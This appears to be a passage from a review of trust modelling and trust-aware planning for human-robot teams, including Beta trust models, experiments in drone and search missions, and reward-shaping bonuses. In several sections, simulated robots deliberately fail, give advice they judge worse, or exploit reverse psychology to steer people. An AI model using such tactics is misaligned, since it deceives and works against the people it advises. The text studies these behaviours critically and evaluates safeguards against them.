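Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 participants. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, and could see the display for only one of these two tasks at a time. An automated detector, set to be right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, signalled whether there was a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as a newcomer and took the prior from the other 38. The model received the newcomer's first ten ratings and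 then one rating every ten trials.

The root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.072, or about seven points on a 100-point slider. Asking for ratings more often reduced the error more than extending the initial run of ratings did. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials, while extending the initial run from 5 to 40 trials reduced it only from 0.076 to 0.068. The model still needed some questionnaires, although it was built partly to avoid repeated questions.

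Guo and Yang also compared it with two older models, OPTIMo and a time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992, which predicts trust from its previous value, recent performance and faults. The older models' errors were 0.139 and 0.101, respectively. Both use linear updates, so they do not capture stabilisation, and their predictions can fall outside the 0 to 1 range. However, Guo and Yang had reduced both models to use only the robot's performance. OPTIMo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as decisions to intervene, so its error here is weak evidence of how well the full version works. Guo and Yang also did not test the simplest forecast, which repeats the person's last rating until a new one arrives. That forecast might have done well too, because most participants' trust settled during the session.

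### What counts as a success

In the drone task, the performance indicator p is easy to define because the detector is either right or wrong. In 2021, Guo, Shi and Yang applied the same idea to the search mission, where advice succeeds if it matches the presence or absence of a threat.

This rule takes no account of what protection costs. In their 2022 experiment, Bhat and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of rewards. Once the team knows whether the site held a threat, the robot works out the reward for following the advice and the reward for doing the opposite. The advice succeeds if following it gives the better result. The 2022 model had a single pair of weights for health and time. In the later version, which Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang used in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, the comparison uses the person's own weights and counts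 a tie as a success:

p = 1 if R_h(recommended action) ≥ R_h(other action), and 0 otherwise

Two people can see the same advice and the same threats and end with different levels of trust. Suppose the robot recommends the armoured robot at five sites, three of which turn out to hold threats, and both health and time costs are 10. A person with a health weight of 0.8 counts three successes and two failures. A person with a health weight of 0.4 counts five failures, because even at a site with a threat, entering without the armoured robot loses 4 and waiting for it loses 6. If both start with alpha and beta at 10, and have gains of 2 for a success and 5 for a failure, their trust ends at 0.44 and 0.22 respectively.

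The health weight w that separates these two people is 0.5 only because the health and time costs are equal. In general, at a site with a threat, the armoured robot is the better choice in hindsight when w × (health cost) is at least (1 − w) × (time cost). If the health cost were 30 and the time cost were still 10, the threshold would be 0.25, and the person with a health weight of 0.4 would agree with the other about every site.

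The new indicator is still binary. For a person with a health weight of 0.9, sending the armoured robot into an empty site reduces the reward by 1, while meeting a threat unprotected reduces it by 8 more than meeting it with protection would. Both mistakes add the same v^f to beta. People probably don't react equally to a short delay and a serious injury, and fitting a model with separate gains for the two kinds of error would be one way to test this.

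Bhat and colleagues consider the response model easy to extend to more than two actions, but the trust update hard to extend. With a third action, a recommendation could turn out better than one alternative and worse than another. They also point out that people might be content with any result that is good enough.

### Good advice that fails in hindsight

The robot chooses its advice before anyone knows what is inside the site, and the person in this model judges that advice afterwards. Suppose the health weight is 0.9 and the probability of a threat is 0.2. Sending the armoured robot gives a certain loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, while entering directly gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a robot with the same weights as the person should recommend sending the armoured robot.

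The site turns out to be empty in 80% of cases. The person then loses 1.0 by using the armoured robot and would have lost nothing by entering directly, so p is 0. The advice counts as a success only in the other 20% of cases, when the person loses 1.0 by using the robot but would have lost 9.0 by entering.

Over ten such sites, good advice typically produces two successes and eight failures, which would lower the trust of the person from the table from 0.50 to 0.22. If the robot recommended entering every time, it would typically have eight successes and two failures, and trust would rise to 0.57. But someone who followed that advice would have an expected cost of 18 over the ten sites, compared with 10 for the good advice.

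This conflict arises because the two judgements start to favour the armoured robot at different threat probabilities. With equal costs, using the robot has the higher expected reward once the threat probability exceeds (1 − w)/w, where w is the health weight. If w is above 0.5, using the robot is more likely to look right afterwards only once the threat probability exceeds 0.5.

| Health weight | Armoured robot is the better bet above | Better bet usually fails in hindsight between |
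|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | nowhere |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 and 0.50 |

Very cautious people are affected most, because most precautions are worth taking for them even though most turn out to be unnecessary. The opposite happens over a narrower range for a less cautious person, with a health weight of 0.6, when advice to enter is sound but usually leads to a threat. Bhat and colleagues found the effect in simulation, where trust stayed low even when an extremely cautious person worked with an equally cautious robot.

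It is less certain that real people judge advice this way. Psychologists call judging a decision by its result "outcome bias", and Bhat and colleagues assume that people generally care more about observed outcomes than expected ones. Their rating screen reminded participants of both the drone's threat reading and what was actually inside the site, so participants could have judged the advice either way. This could be tested by fitting the trust model to the same ratings twice, once with p based on the realised reward and once with p based on the expected reward, and looking at the sites where the two disagree. None of the Michigan papers reports such a test.

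### The 2022 experiment

The main test of the reward-based indicator is the 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues. They recruited 46 people and excluded one who failed an attention check. The remaining 45 each searched 100 houses, which took 51.5 minutes on average, and rated their trust after every house. An injury reduced health by 5 points, and deploying the armoured robot took about 10 seconds. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10 for finishing quickly and in good health. The experimenters told them the drone was imperfect but that its recommendations would help them achieve both goals.

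The model used all the ratings from the first 20 houses to estimate four parameters for each participant, then updated them with a rating after every fifth house. Its RMSE was 0.127, with a standard deviation of 0.078 across participants. On the drone data, the same model had an error of 0.064 when it received a rating every fifth trial, after only ten initial ratings. The tasks differ in many ways, so the two errors are not directly comparable, but trust was harder to predict when each recommendation involved a trade-off, possibly because participants weighed health and time differently while the model used the same weights for all of them.

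Bhat and colleagues show the ratings of one representative participant, whose trust often fell after advice with p = 0 and rose after advice with p = 1. They don't report how the error would have changed under the older definition of p, so the experiment supports the reward-based indicator but doesn't show that it is better than the older one.

### Three types of trust dynamics

An average error can hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang had already noticed that a few of their 39 participants behaved nothing like the model, including four who reported very low trust almost throughout. They grouped participants by two features, the model's prediction error and the average logarithm of trust, using *k-means clustering*, a method that puts similar cases together. Bhat and colleagues did the same in 2022 and found the same three groups:

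- *Bayesian decision makers* have fairly high trust that changes roughly as the model predicts.
- *Disbelievers* have low trust throughout, and the model predicts it well.
- *Oscillators* have trust that swings widely, and the model predicts it badly.

In the 2022 experiment, disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups and were less extroverted than the oscillators. They may also have been less agreeable, but the evidence for this was weaker. Oscillators reported more frustration with the task than Bayesian decision makers did.

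In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) repeated the analysis with 130 people. They used a task similar to the four-drone one and lowered the detector's reliability to between 62% and 70%, because earlier studies had used machines that were right at least 70% of the time. They found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 14 oscillators and 25 disbelievers. The proportions of the three types did not differ significantly between reliability levels, although the range of levels was narrow. The table gives the average fitted values for each group.

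| Group | People | alpha_0 | beta_0 | v^s | v^f | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 231.9 | 128.4 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 71.8 | 335.2 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

The model fails for the oscillators, with a typical error of 24 points on a 100-point scale. This is partly by definition, since people are assigned to the group for having large prediction errors. Their small fitted starting values allow ratings to scatter widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, while their fitted gains are so close to zero that a success or failure hardly moves the mean. The model therefore treats an oscillator's swings as noise around a nearly constant level. The robot's record of successes and failures does not explain these swings, though something else may well be driving them.

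For disbelievers, the prediction error is low because their trust changes little. A disbeliever with the group's average values starts with a trust of 0.18, and one failure adds as much to beta as 15 successes add to alpha. A robot could predict this person's ratings accurately and still be almost unable to raise them, which matters for a planner designed to build trust for later benefit.

Much of the model's accuracy for the Bayesian decision makers may come from ratings that barely changed. With the group's average values, trust starts at 0.64, rises by about 0.002 after a success and falls by about 0.003 after a failure. After 100 trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time, it would be 0.66, though some individuals surely changed more. Chung and Yang also updated the fit after every trial, so each prediction used all the earlier ratings.

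On average, this group's gain for successes is slightly larger than its gain for failures. Failures still reduce trust a little more than successes raise it, but only because trust starts well above 0.5. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) also suggests that a strong negativity bias is far from universal. It fitted a different kind of model, whose linear update rule switches with circumstances, to data from 51 people supervising a robot. The fitted trust dynamics were "ambivalent" with respect to performance for 59.2% of participants, "pessimistic" for 32.6% and "optimistic" for 8.2%. A model with separate gains for each person can represent all these patterns, which is a good reason to estimate the gains from data instead of fixing them in advance.

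Disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment checked the pictures themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. The checking took time away from steering, on which disbelievers scored 562 out of 1,000 and Bayesian decision makers scored 695. The two groups' detection scores did not differ significantly, so the disbelievers' distrust lowered their overall score.

Recognising oscillators and disbelievers before the mission starts would help. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found seven that differed between the groups. Disbelievers scored higher on neuroticism and expected less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, intellect, positive mood and "masculinity", a scale of belief in distinct gender roles. With 28 tests at the 5% level, we would expect one or two such differences by chance, and none of the seven would remain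 significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Disbelievers' low expectations of automation and the gap in extraversion between disbelievers and oscillators are the most credible findings, because both also appeared in 2022.

A decision tree using the seven characteristics put 70% of people in the right group. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also be right for 70% of the sample. The tree correctly identified 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in the test data, whom that approach would miss, but the test data covered only about 26 people.

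### Other estimators and what they need

The Beta model estimates trust only from outcomes and ratings, not from what the person does. Hidden Markov models instead infer trust from behavior. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* uses one with two hidden states, high and low trust. It infers the current state from whether the person lets a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steers it by hand, along with the outcome of the delivery and anything the robot said after a failure. The model does not need ratings, which the experiment used only as a check.

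This model includes the robot's messages, so it can describe how they affect trust after a failure. The Beta model cannot, because it adds v^f after a failure whatever the robot says. High trust survived a failure with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation and 0.67 if it apologised and promised to do better. These estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people, who made 60 decisions each. The robot failed a quarter of its deliveries, so each of the four messages can have followed only about 60 failures. The model also uses one set of probabilities for all 16 people, whereas the Beta model has separate parameters for each person.

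Physiological estimators estimate trust from bodily signals. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to take turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks. Their system combines heart, skin and muscle signals with a score for the stack's stability. It classified trust as low, medium or high with 81.1% accuracy, and reached 74.3% on a seven-level scale. On the three-level task, the stability score alone achieved 73.1% and the body signals alone 78.5%. Much of the accuracy was therefore achievable from task performance alone, although adding the body signals improved it.

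*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses indicators of human and robot behaviour to predict which robot movements people would prefer on grounds of trust, without attaching anything to the person. The aim is to adjust the robot's speed and its distance from the person based on their body language, without asking for feedback.

These methods were designed for different settings, and each would meet its own difficulty in the search mission.

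| Estimator | What it needs during the task | Difficulty in the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model of Guo and Yang | Success or failure of each recommendation, occasional ratings | The robot must know how the person judges outcomes |
| OPTIMo | The machine's performance and the person's behaviour | People may agree with the advice for their own reasons |
| *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* | Outcomes, the robot's messages and the person's choices | People may agree with the advice for their own reasons |
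| *PPTP* | Heart, skin and muscle signals, and a performance score | The person must wear sensors, and physical effort and danger also affect the signals |
| *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* | Body language and the robot's movements | The adviser has no body moving near the person |

A system that does not ask for ratings during the task can still need them for training. *PPTP* used questionnaires that participants filled in after every block as training data, and treated trust as constant between questionnaires. A system trained this way learns to reproduce what people say about their trust. If those answers poorly predict whether someone will take advice, more accurate sensors will not fix the problem.

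## How the robot plans when trust matters

A recommendation affects the reward at the current site by influencing what the person chooses, and the rewards at later sites by changing how much the person trusts the robot. With a model of how trust changes and how the person responds to recommendations, the robot can estimate both effects and plan its advice for the whole mission.

### Working backwards from the last site

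Bhat and colleagues solve the trust-aware MDP by value iteration, which begins at the last site and works back to the first. Let s be the pair (alpha, beta) before site n, and let V_n(s) be the highest total reward the robot can expect from that site to the end of the mission. For each recommendation a, the robot calculates

Q_n(s, a) = E[R_r(a)] + gamma × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_{n+1}(s′)

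V_n(s) = the larger of the two values of Q_n(s, a)

E[R_r(a)] is the robot's expected reward at site n, averaged over the person's possible replies to the advice, and gamma is the discount factor. No rewards follow the last site, so the second term disappears there and the robot picks the recommendation with the higher expected immediate reward. The robot calculates V_N this way for every possible pair, then uses those values to calculate V_{N−1}, and so on back to the first site.

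A mission with two sites is short enough to solve by hand. Suppose the person and the robot both have a health weight of 0.8, the penalties for losing health and losing time are both 10, kappa is 1 and gamma is 0.9. The person follows the bounded rationality disuse model, starts with alpha and beta at 10, and has trust gains of 2 for a success and 5 for a failure. The probability of a threat is 0.3 at the first site and 0.1 at the second.

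At the second site, entering directly has an expected loss of 0.8, and using the armoured robot has a loss of 2. The person's trust on arrival is 0.545 if the first recommendation succeeded and 0.4 if it failed. The table gives the expected loss at the second site in each case.

| Pair before site 2 | Trust | Loss if the robot recommends entering | Loss if it recommends the armoured robot |
|---|---|---|---|
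| (12, 10) | 0.545 | 0.926 | 1.581 |
| (10, 15) | 0.400 | 0.967 | 1.447 |

The robot should recommend entering in both cases, so the values of the two pairs are −0.926 and −0.967. Ending the first site with the higher level of trust is worth about 0.04.

At the first site, using the armoured robot loses 2 and entering loses 2.4 on average. Recommending the armoured robot gives an immediate expected loss of 2.080, because some people will set the advice aside and enter. The recommendation succeeds only if there is a threat, which has a probability of 0.3, so the discounted loss at the second site is 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.926 + 0.7 × 0.967) = 0.859. Recommending entry gives an immediate expected loss of 2.280 and a discounted loss of 0.845 at the second site.

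The total loss is 2.94 for recommending the armoured robot and 3.12 for recommending entry, so the robot recommends the armoured robot. Later losses favour recommending entry by 0.015, because that advice is more likely to look right afterwards, but the loss at the current site favours the armoured robot by 0.2.

### Clearing the easy objects first

Chen and colleagues showed early on that this kind of planning can help real teams. Besides the bottles and the wine glass, the robot arm in their task had to clear a can of fish, which earned 2 points if the robot moved it successfully and lost 4 if the robot dropped it. The can's reward and risk were both between those of the bottles and the glass.

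Chen and colleagues solved their POMDP with the SARSOP algorithm, which computes a policy in advance. They estimate that SARSOP can handle a table with about nine objects, and suggest that larger tasks would need a method that plans only from the robot's current belief.

They compared this planner with a "myopic" robot whose model of the person ignored trust. In an online experiment, 101 people watched videos of the trust-aware robot and 100 watched the myopic one, deciding for each object whether to intervene. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten in each condition. The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention lowered the team's score.

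| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Difference in team reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| p-value for team reward | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The effect was larger with the real robot, which is encouraging, but ten people per condition is a small sample. Chen and colleagues suggest that some online participants paid less attention, and that watching a video differs from standing next to a robot.

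It is less clear how much of the gain came from tracking each person's trust. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. In its model, people responded the same way whatever the order, and later rewards were discounted by only 1% per step, so the order made almost no difference to its expected reward. A robot that always cleared the bottles first, without estimating anyone's trust, might have done just as well as the planner, but neither experiment included such a robot.

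Mangalindan and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, testing their trust-aware policy against the best policy that did not account for trust. Their robot could either try to collect an object by itself or ask its human supervisor for help. The trust-aware policy performed better in a human experiment. Their fitted model also suggests that asking for help with a difficult object can increase trust, even though the robot doesn't try to collect it.

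Trust ratings in Chen and colleagues' experiments rose similarly in both conditions, even though people intervened less with the trust-aware robot. Chen and colleagues think this is because early successes have a larger effect on trust. Participants who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start saw an impressive success, which made up for the interventions of others. When the researchers fitted a new trust model with separate effects for the first two objects and the last three, the planner moved the can second, early enough for a success to have the stronger effect.

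### When more trust means less reward

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times in ten. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team does much better if the person intervenes. High trust becomes a problem here because it makes the person less likely to intervene.

If this robot cannot fail on purpose, its best plan is to reach for the glass first, while trust is still low and the person is likely to stop it. Chen and colleagues then allowed it to fail deliberately, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3 so that dropping one would lose little reward. The robot began with the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it proceed, the robot inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose to lower it before reaching for the glass. If the person intervened on the can, trust was already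 low enough, and the robot reached for the glass on its third move.

By contrast, a robot that maximised trust went for the glass first, because a person who intervenes never sees the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its average reward was −1.67, compared with −1.33 for the robot that maximised team reward. The difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but it shows that the two goals can require different plans.

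The deliberate failures work only because the model represents trust as a single number. In the model, dropping a bottle lowers the person's trust in the robot's ability to move anything, including the glass. A real person might conclude that the robot is bad with bottles, or that it is broken. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions, and they did not test deliberate failures on people.

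Chen and colleagues justify the tactic partly by noting that their robot arm cannot speak. They also argue that people may ignore a spoken warning from a machine that has worked well for a long time, as some drivers do with Tesla's Autopilot. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose a less deceptive approach for search and rescue teams. They recommend "satisficing" trust, or keeping it good enough for the task. The team can build trust, or lower it when the robot is becoming less suited to the task. It can also reduce the amount of trust it needs by giving people more direct control of the robot. In the table-clearing task, the robot could leave the glass to the person. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested their framework as a whole, but it avoids having the robot misrepresent what it can do.

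### Advice that the robot wants people to reject

In the search mission, a planner can exploit low trust differently, by recommending the opposite of the action that the plan requires. Under the reverse psychology model, a person with a trust of 0.2 has a 0.8 probability of doing the opposite of what the robot recommends. To get this person to enter without protection, the robot should recommend protection.

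The 2021 simulations by Guo and colleagues show how strong this incentive is. At a site with a threat probability of 0.06, the average loss is 12.2 without protective gear and 50.7 with it. At a trust of 0.2, honest advice to enter without gear would give an expected loss of 43.0, because most people would put the gear on, while wrong advice to wear it would give 19.9.

Wrong advice usually fails, which lowers trust further and makes the person even more likely to do the opposite next time. A person with no trust is as easy to steer as one with complete trust. Guo and colleagues found that the robot's values for high and low trust were nearly symmetrical, and that its advice switched at a trust of about 0.5. The robot built trust with good advice above that level and destroyed it with bad advice below. The switch came slightly above 0.5 at every site except the last, because in these simulations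 a failure added 20 to beta while a success added only 10 to alpha. From the middle of the scale, the robot could therefore make a person reliably distrustful faster than reliably trusting.

With an accurate robot and reverse-psychology humans, simulated teams that started with a trust of 0.33 scored −768 on average, better than the −798 of teams that started at 0.67. Trust in the first group fell to 0.22 by the end of the 15 sites. Guo and colleagues warn that people treated this way might eventually stop using the robot, a risk that a planner for a single mission does not consider.

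The robot did not manipulate people in this way when it assumed the disuse model, in which wrong advice never makes the right action more likely. It also valued high trust over low trust, as long as it treated its own threat estimate as correct. When Guo and colleagues made the planner use the threat level reported to the human instead, low trust became more valuable because the robot preferred to leave the decision to the human.

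### A bonus for earning trust

To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its recommendation matched the presence or absence of a threat. At site k, the bonus was

80 / (1 + exp(0.5 × k))

This bonus is 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and only 0.04 at the fifteenth. It is meant to make the robot earn trust early and then concentrate on the task. At the site with a threat probability of 0.06, honest advice succeeds 94% of the time and wrong advice 6% of the time. If that site comes first, honest advice earns about 27 more points in expected bonus than wrong advice, which outweighs the 23 points the robot would gain by manipulating a person with a trust of 0.2.

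The table shows the average results for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33.

| How the human behaves | What the robot assumes | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −713 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

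The bonus lowered the score by 65 points when people really did the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommended. When the robot wrongly expected them to do so, the bonus raised the score by 46 points, because it prevented much of the robot's bad advice. There is little evidence for reverse psychology, so protection against a wrong model may be the best argument for the bonus. But a robot that assumed the disuse model from the start did better still, and the bonus made almost no difference to that robot's score.

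Final trust of 0.35 is barely above its starting value. The bonus fades whether or not the robot has gained the person's trust, and Guo and colleagues found that the robot still manipulated distrustful people at the last site. They chose the size and timing of the bonus by hand, with no guarantee about how much task reward the robot might lose because of it.

### A limit on what the bonus can cost

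In 2023, Guo and colleagues designed a bonus with such a guarantee, using a technique called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function Phi, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Whenever the state changes from s to s′, the robot receives an extra reward of

gamma × Phi(s′) − Phi(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged when a task goes on forever. A search mission ends after N sites, so the extra reward can change the optimal policy, and the size of that change still has to be determined.

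The proof adds up the extra rewards over the mission. The reward at site n carries a discount of gamma^(n−1), so over two sites the total is

[gamma × Phi(s_2) − Phi(s_1)] + [gamma² × Phi(s_3) − gamma × Phi(s_2)]

The two terms with Phi(s_2) cancel. The same happens at every intermediate site of a longer mission, leaving only

gamma^N × Phi(s_{N+1}) − Phi(s_1)

where s_{N+1} is the state after the last site. The starting state is the same for every policy, so a policy can affect the total only through the final state.

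Let A be the best policy for the original reward, and let B be the best policy once the robot also receives the extra reward. By definition, B's total with the extra reward is at least as high as A's. Any task reward that the team loses by switching from A to B must therefore be covered by a gain in the final potential:

loss in task reward ≤ gamma^N × (expected final Phi under B − expected final Phi under A)

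If the difference in brackets is at most gamma^(−N) × epsilon, the loss is at most epsilon, which completes the proof. The designer can set epsilon to the largest acceptable loss.

For the search mission, Guo and colleagues use a potential that is proportional to alpha:

Phi = gamma^(−N) × epsilon × alpha / (N × v^s)

If K of the robot's N recommendations succeed, alpha rises by K × v^s over the mission. Substituting this into the total above gives epsilon × K/N, plus a constant that depends only on the starting state. Apart from that constant, the robot receives between 0, if every recommendation fails, and epsilon, if all succeed.

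The team's loss in task reward is at most epsilon times the increase in the expected share of successes. With an epsilon of 30, raising that share from 40% to 70% lowers task reward by at most 9 points. The expected share can't fall, because the robot would then be giving up bonus without gaining any task reward.

With this bonus, the robot's incentive to give good advice grows relative to the task reward over the mission, whereas in the 2021 version it fades. Each success adds epsilon/N to the total whether it comes early or late, but the discount shrinks later task rewards. In a mission of 15 sites with a gamma of 0.9, the task reward at the last site counts for only 23% of its undiscounted value, while the bonus there still counts in full.

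### What the shaped robot recommends

Guo and colleagues tested the shaping reward on simulated reverse-psychology humans whose trust gains the robot already knew. They looked at the robot's first recommendation when it estimated the threat probability at 0.06, which made entering without gear the trustworthy advice.

With an epsilon of 0, the robot gave this advice only to people whose trust was above about 0.5. With an epsilon of 30, it also gave the advice to some people with lower trust. With an epsilon of 300, it gave honest advice at most levels of trust.

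A rough calculation shows why an epsilon of 30 has a modest effect. If the mission had 15 sites, as in 2021, each success would be worth 2 points. The two actions at the first site differ by 38 points, so a 2-point bonus can outweigh that difference only when the person is almost equally likely to follow or reject the advice. Considering only this site, honest advice would be better at any trust above 0.48. With an epsilon of 300, it would be better at any trust above 0.27.

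The guarantee is weak at the settings that substantially change the robot's behaviour. In a mission of 15 sites with an average loss of about 50 per site, the total discounted loss is around 400. A bound of 300 on the additional loss of reward is therefore not very reassuring, even if the actual additional loss is much smaller.

Guo and colleagues also noticed that with a large epsilon, the robot's total value, including the shaping reward, was higher when people started with low trust. They suggest that the robot has more opportunity to earn the trust reward with distrustful people. A simpler explanation is the constant in the total, which is negative and grows in size with the starting value of alpha. A robot whose partner starts with a lot of good experience therefore begins with a larger deduction. This deduction is the same whatever the robot does, so it doesn't affect the robot's advice.

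Guo and colleagues mention that the same technique could use a potential that rewards moving trust towards a chosen level instead of always increasing it. This would suit a robot that people trust too much, but they did not simulate it.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) also balances trust against another goal. Its planner trades off the long-term influence a robot gains by being unpredictable against the trust it gains by being transparent. It models the person's current strategy separately from their slowly changing beliefs about the robot. In a user study, people trusted this robot more than robots that pursued only influence, without the loss in task performance that came from pursuing only trust. This suggests that a planner can find a useful balance with real people, though the interaction studied was not advice-giving.

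### Does a better model of people make the bonus unnecessary?

In 2023, Bhat and colleagues argued that the bounded rationality disuse model eliminates manipulation if the person and the robot share the same values, so the robot needs no reward for gaining trust. Part of this claim follows from the model, because recommending an action adds exactly t, which is never negative, to the probability that the person does it.

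A recommendation is honest if it names the action with the higher expected reward under the robot's own weights. If the two actions' expected rewards differ by d, and the person follows the advice with probability t, honest advice earns t × d more than dishonest advice at the current site. The robot therefore has no reason to recommend one action to get the person to do the other.

However, the calculation covers only the current site. The robot also takes future trust into account, which depends on how its advice looks in hindsight. The two-site mission showed that these two considerations can conflict, so the remaining question is whether the effect on future trust can ever outweigh the effect at the current site.

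#### When the weights are the same

The robot's plan depends on how much trust is worth at a later site. When the robot gives honest advice, trust matters only because a person who ignores the advice may choose the worse action. If the two actions differ in reward by d and the person's rationality coefficient is kappa, they choose the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(kappa × d)) and lose d each time. Their expected loss is never more than about 0.28/kappa, because they rarely choose the worse action when d is large and lose little by it when d is small. With kappa at 1, moving a person from no trust to complete trust therefore gains at most about 0.28 points per site, on a scale where an injury subtracts 10 points before weighting.

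Because trust is worth so little here, the robot should sacrifice only a little for it. In the two-site mission, with the person's health weight at 0.8 like the robot's and the second site unchanged, using the armoured robot at the first site is the better choice once the threat probability there exceeds 0.25. The robot would still recommend entering without it up to a probability of about 0.254, because that advice is more likely to look right afterwards. Even if the mission never ended, this limit could not exceed 0.28. The range in which the armoured robot is the better choice but usually looks wrong afterwards is much wider, from 0.25 to 0.50.

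The range is wider for people with very little trust, because they ignore most advice, so dishonest advice barely reduces the reward at the current site. Suppose this person had started with alpha at 2 and beta at 18, which gives a trust of 0.1, and the threat probability at the first site is 0.3. Honest advice to use the armoured robot gains 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 at that site. If six sites with a threat probability of 0.1 follow, advice to enter gains about 0.045 through higher trust later, so the robot recommends entering. The claim is therefore not strictly true, although the difference here is tiny.

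Trust also becomes more valuable when people decide poorly on their own. At a site with a threat probability of 0.9, moving from no trust to complete trust gains 1.9 points when kappa is 0.1, but less than 0.03 when kappa is 1. A robot that assumes people are less rational therefore has more to gain by making its advice look good.

Unlike in manipulation under reverse psychology, the robot here gains nothing from distrust. It changes its advice only because it expects the person to be better off over the whole mission, measured by the reward weights they share. Still, it knowingly recommends the option it considers worse so that the person will listen later, and many people would object if they found out.

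Adding the trust-seeking bonus to this robot could make its advice worse. The bonus rewards recommendations that look right in hindsight, and for a cautious person these are often not the soundest ones. Guo and colleagues' simulations largely avoided this conflict. With the penalties they used, wearing the gear had the higher expected reward above a threat probability of 0.47 and was more likely to look right above 0.50, so the two criteria disagreed only between those values.

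#### When the weights differ

The robot has a much stronger incentive to build trust when it can use that trust to change people's choices. Bhat, Shi and colleagues describe a planner by Zahedi and colleagues that similarly builds trust and then uses it, but where the robot and the person share a goal. The planner chooses suboptimal plans that people find trustworthy until trust is high, then switches to optimal plans that people may find untrustworthy. If the robot and the person have different goals, the person may not benefit from the switch.

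Suppose the robot has a health weight of 0.5 and the person's is still 0.8, with alpha and beta at 10. The robot knows the person's weight but optimises its own reward, as the non-adaptive learner does. It always prefers entering, because under its own reward the armoured robot is never worth the delay. The threat probability is 0.95 at the first site and 0.4 at the second.

At the second site, the person would prefer to use the armoured robot and, if left to decide alone, would enter only 23% of the time. Entering loses 2 points under the robot's weights, and using the armoured robot loses 5. Moving this person from no trust to complete trust would be worth 2.3 points to the robot, about eight times as much as it would be worth to a robot that shared the person's weights.

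At the first site, the robot's weights favour entering over using the armoured robot, but only by 0.25, so recommending entry would gain the robot 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Recommending the armoured robot will almost certainly look right to the person, and the extra trust is worth 0.27 at the second site. Because 0.27 is more than 0.125, the robot recommends using the armoured robot at the first site and entering at the second.

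The first recommendation happens to match what the person would want, but the second works against them. If the first succeeded, the advice at the second site raises the probability that they enter from 23% to 65%, and their expected loss, measured by their own weights, from 2.28 to 2.78. A trust-seeking bonus would not prevent this, because it would reward the robot both for building trust at the first site and for recommending entry at the second, since a site with a threat probability of 0.4 is probably empty.

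## How the human's reward weights are estimated from behaviour

The planners described so far need the person's health weight, which the robot has to estimate from choices that its own advice may have influenced.

### Inferring rewards from an expert

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats the problem as Bayesian inference because several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour. In one of its examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it may move at random to either of two others. The agent might value that state itself, or it might return only for the chance of reaching the first or the second of the other two. A probability distribution over reward functions can represent all three explanations at once.

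Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and a record of what an expert did in each state. It assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(kappa × Q*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward available after taking that action. Kappa (alpha in the original paper) measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. The method also assumes that the expert follows the same policy throughout, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Multiplying this product by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior distribution.

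The calculation requires a lot of computation because every candidate reward function has its own Q*, and finding each Q* means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample reward functions by a random walk that takes small steps and recomputes the optimal policy only when it changes. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that behaved well but not perfectly. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns a single reward function.

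### An update after every choice

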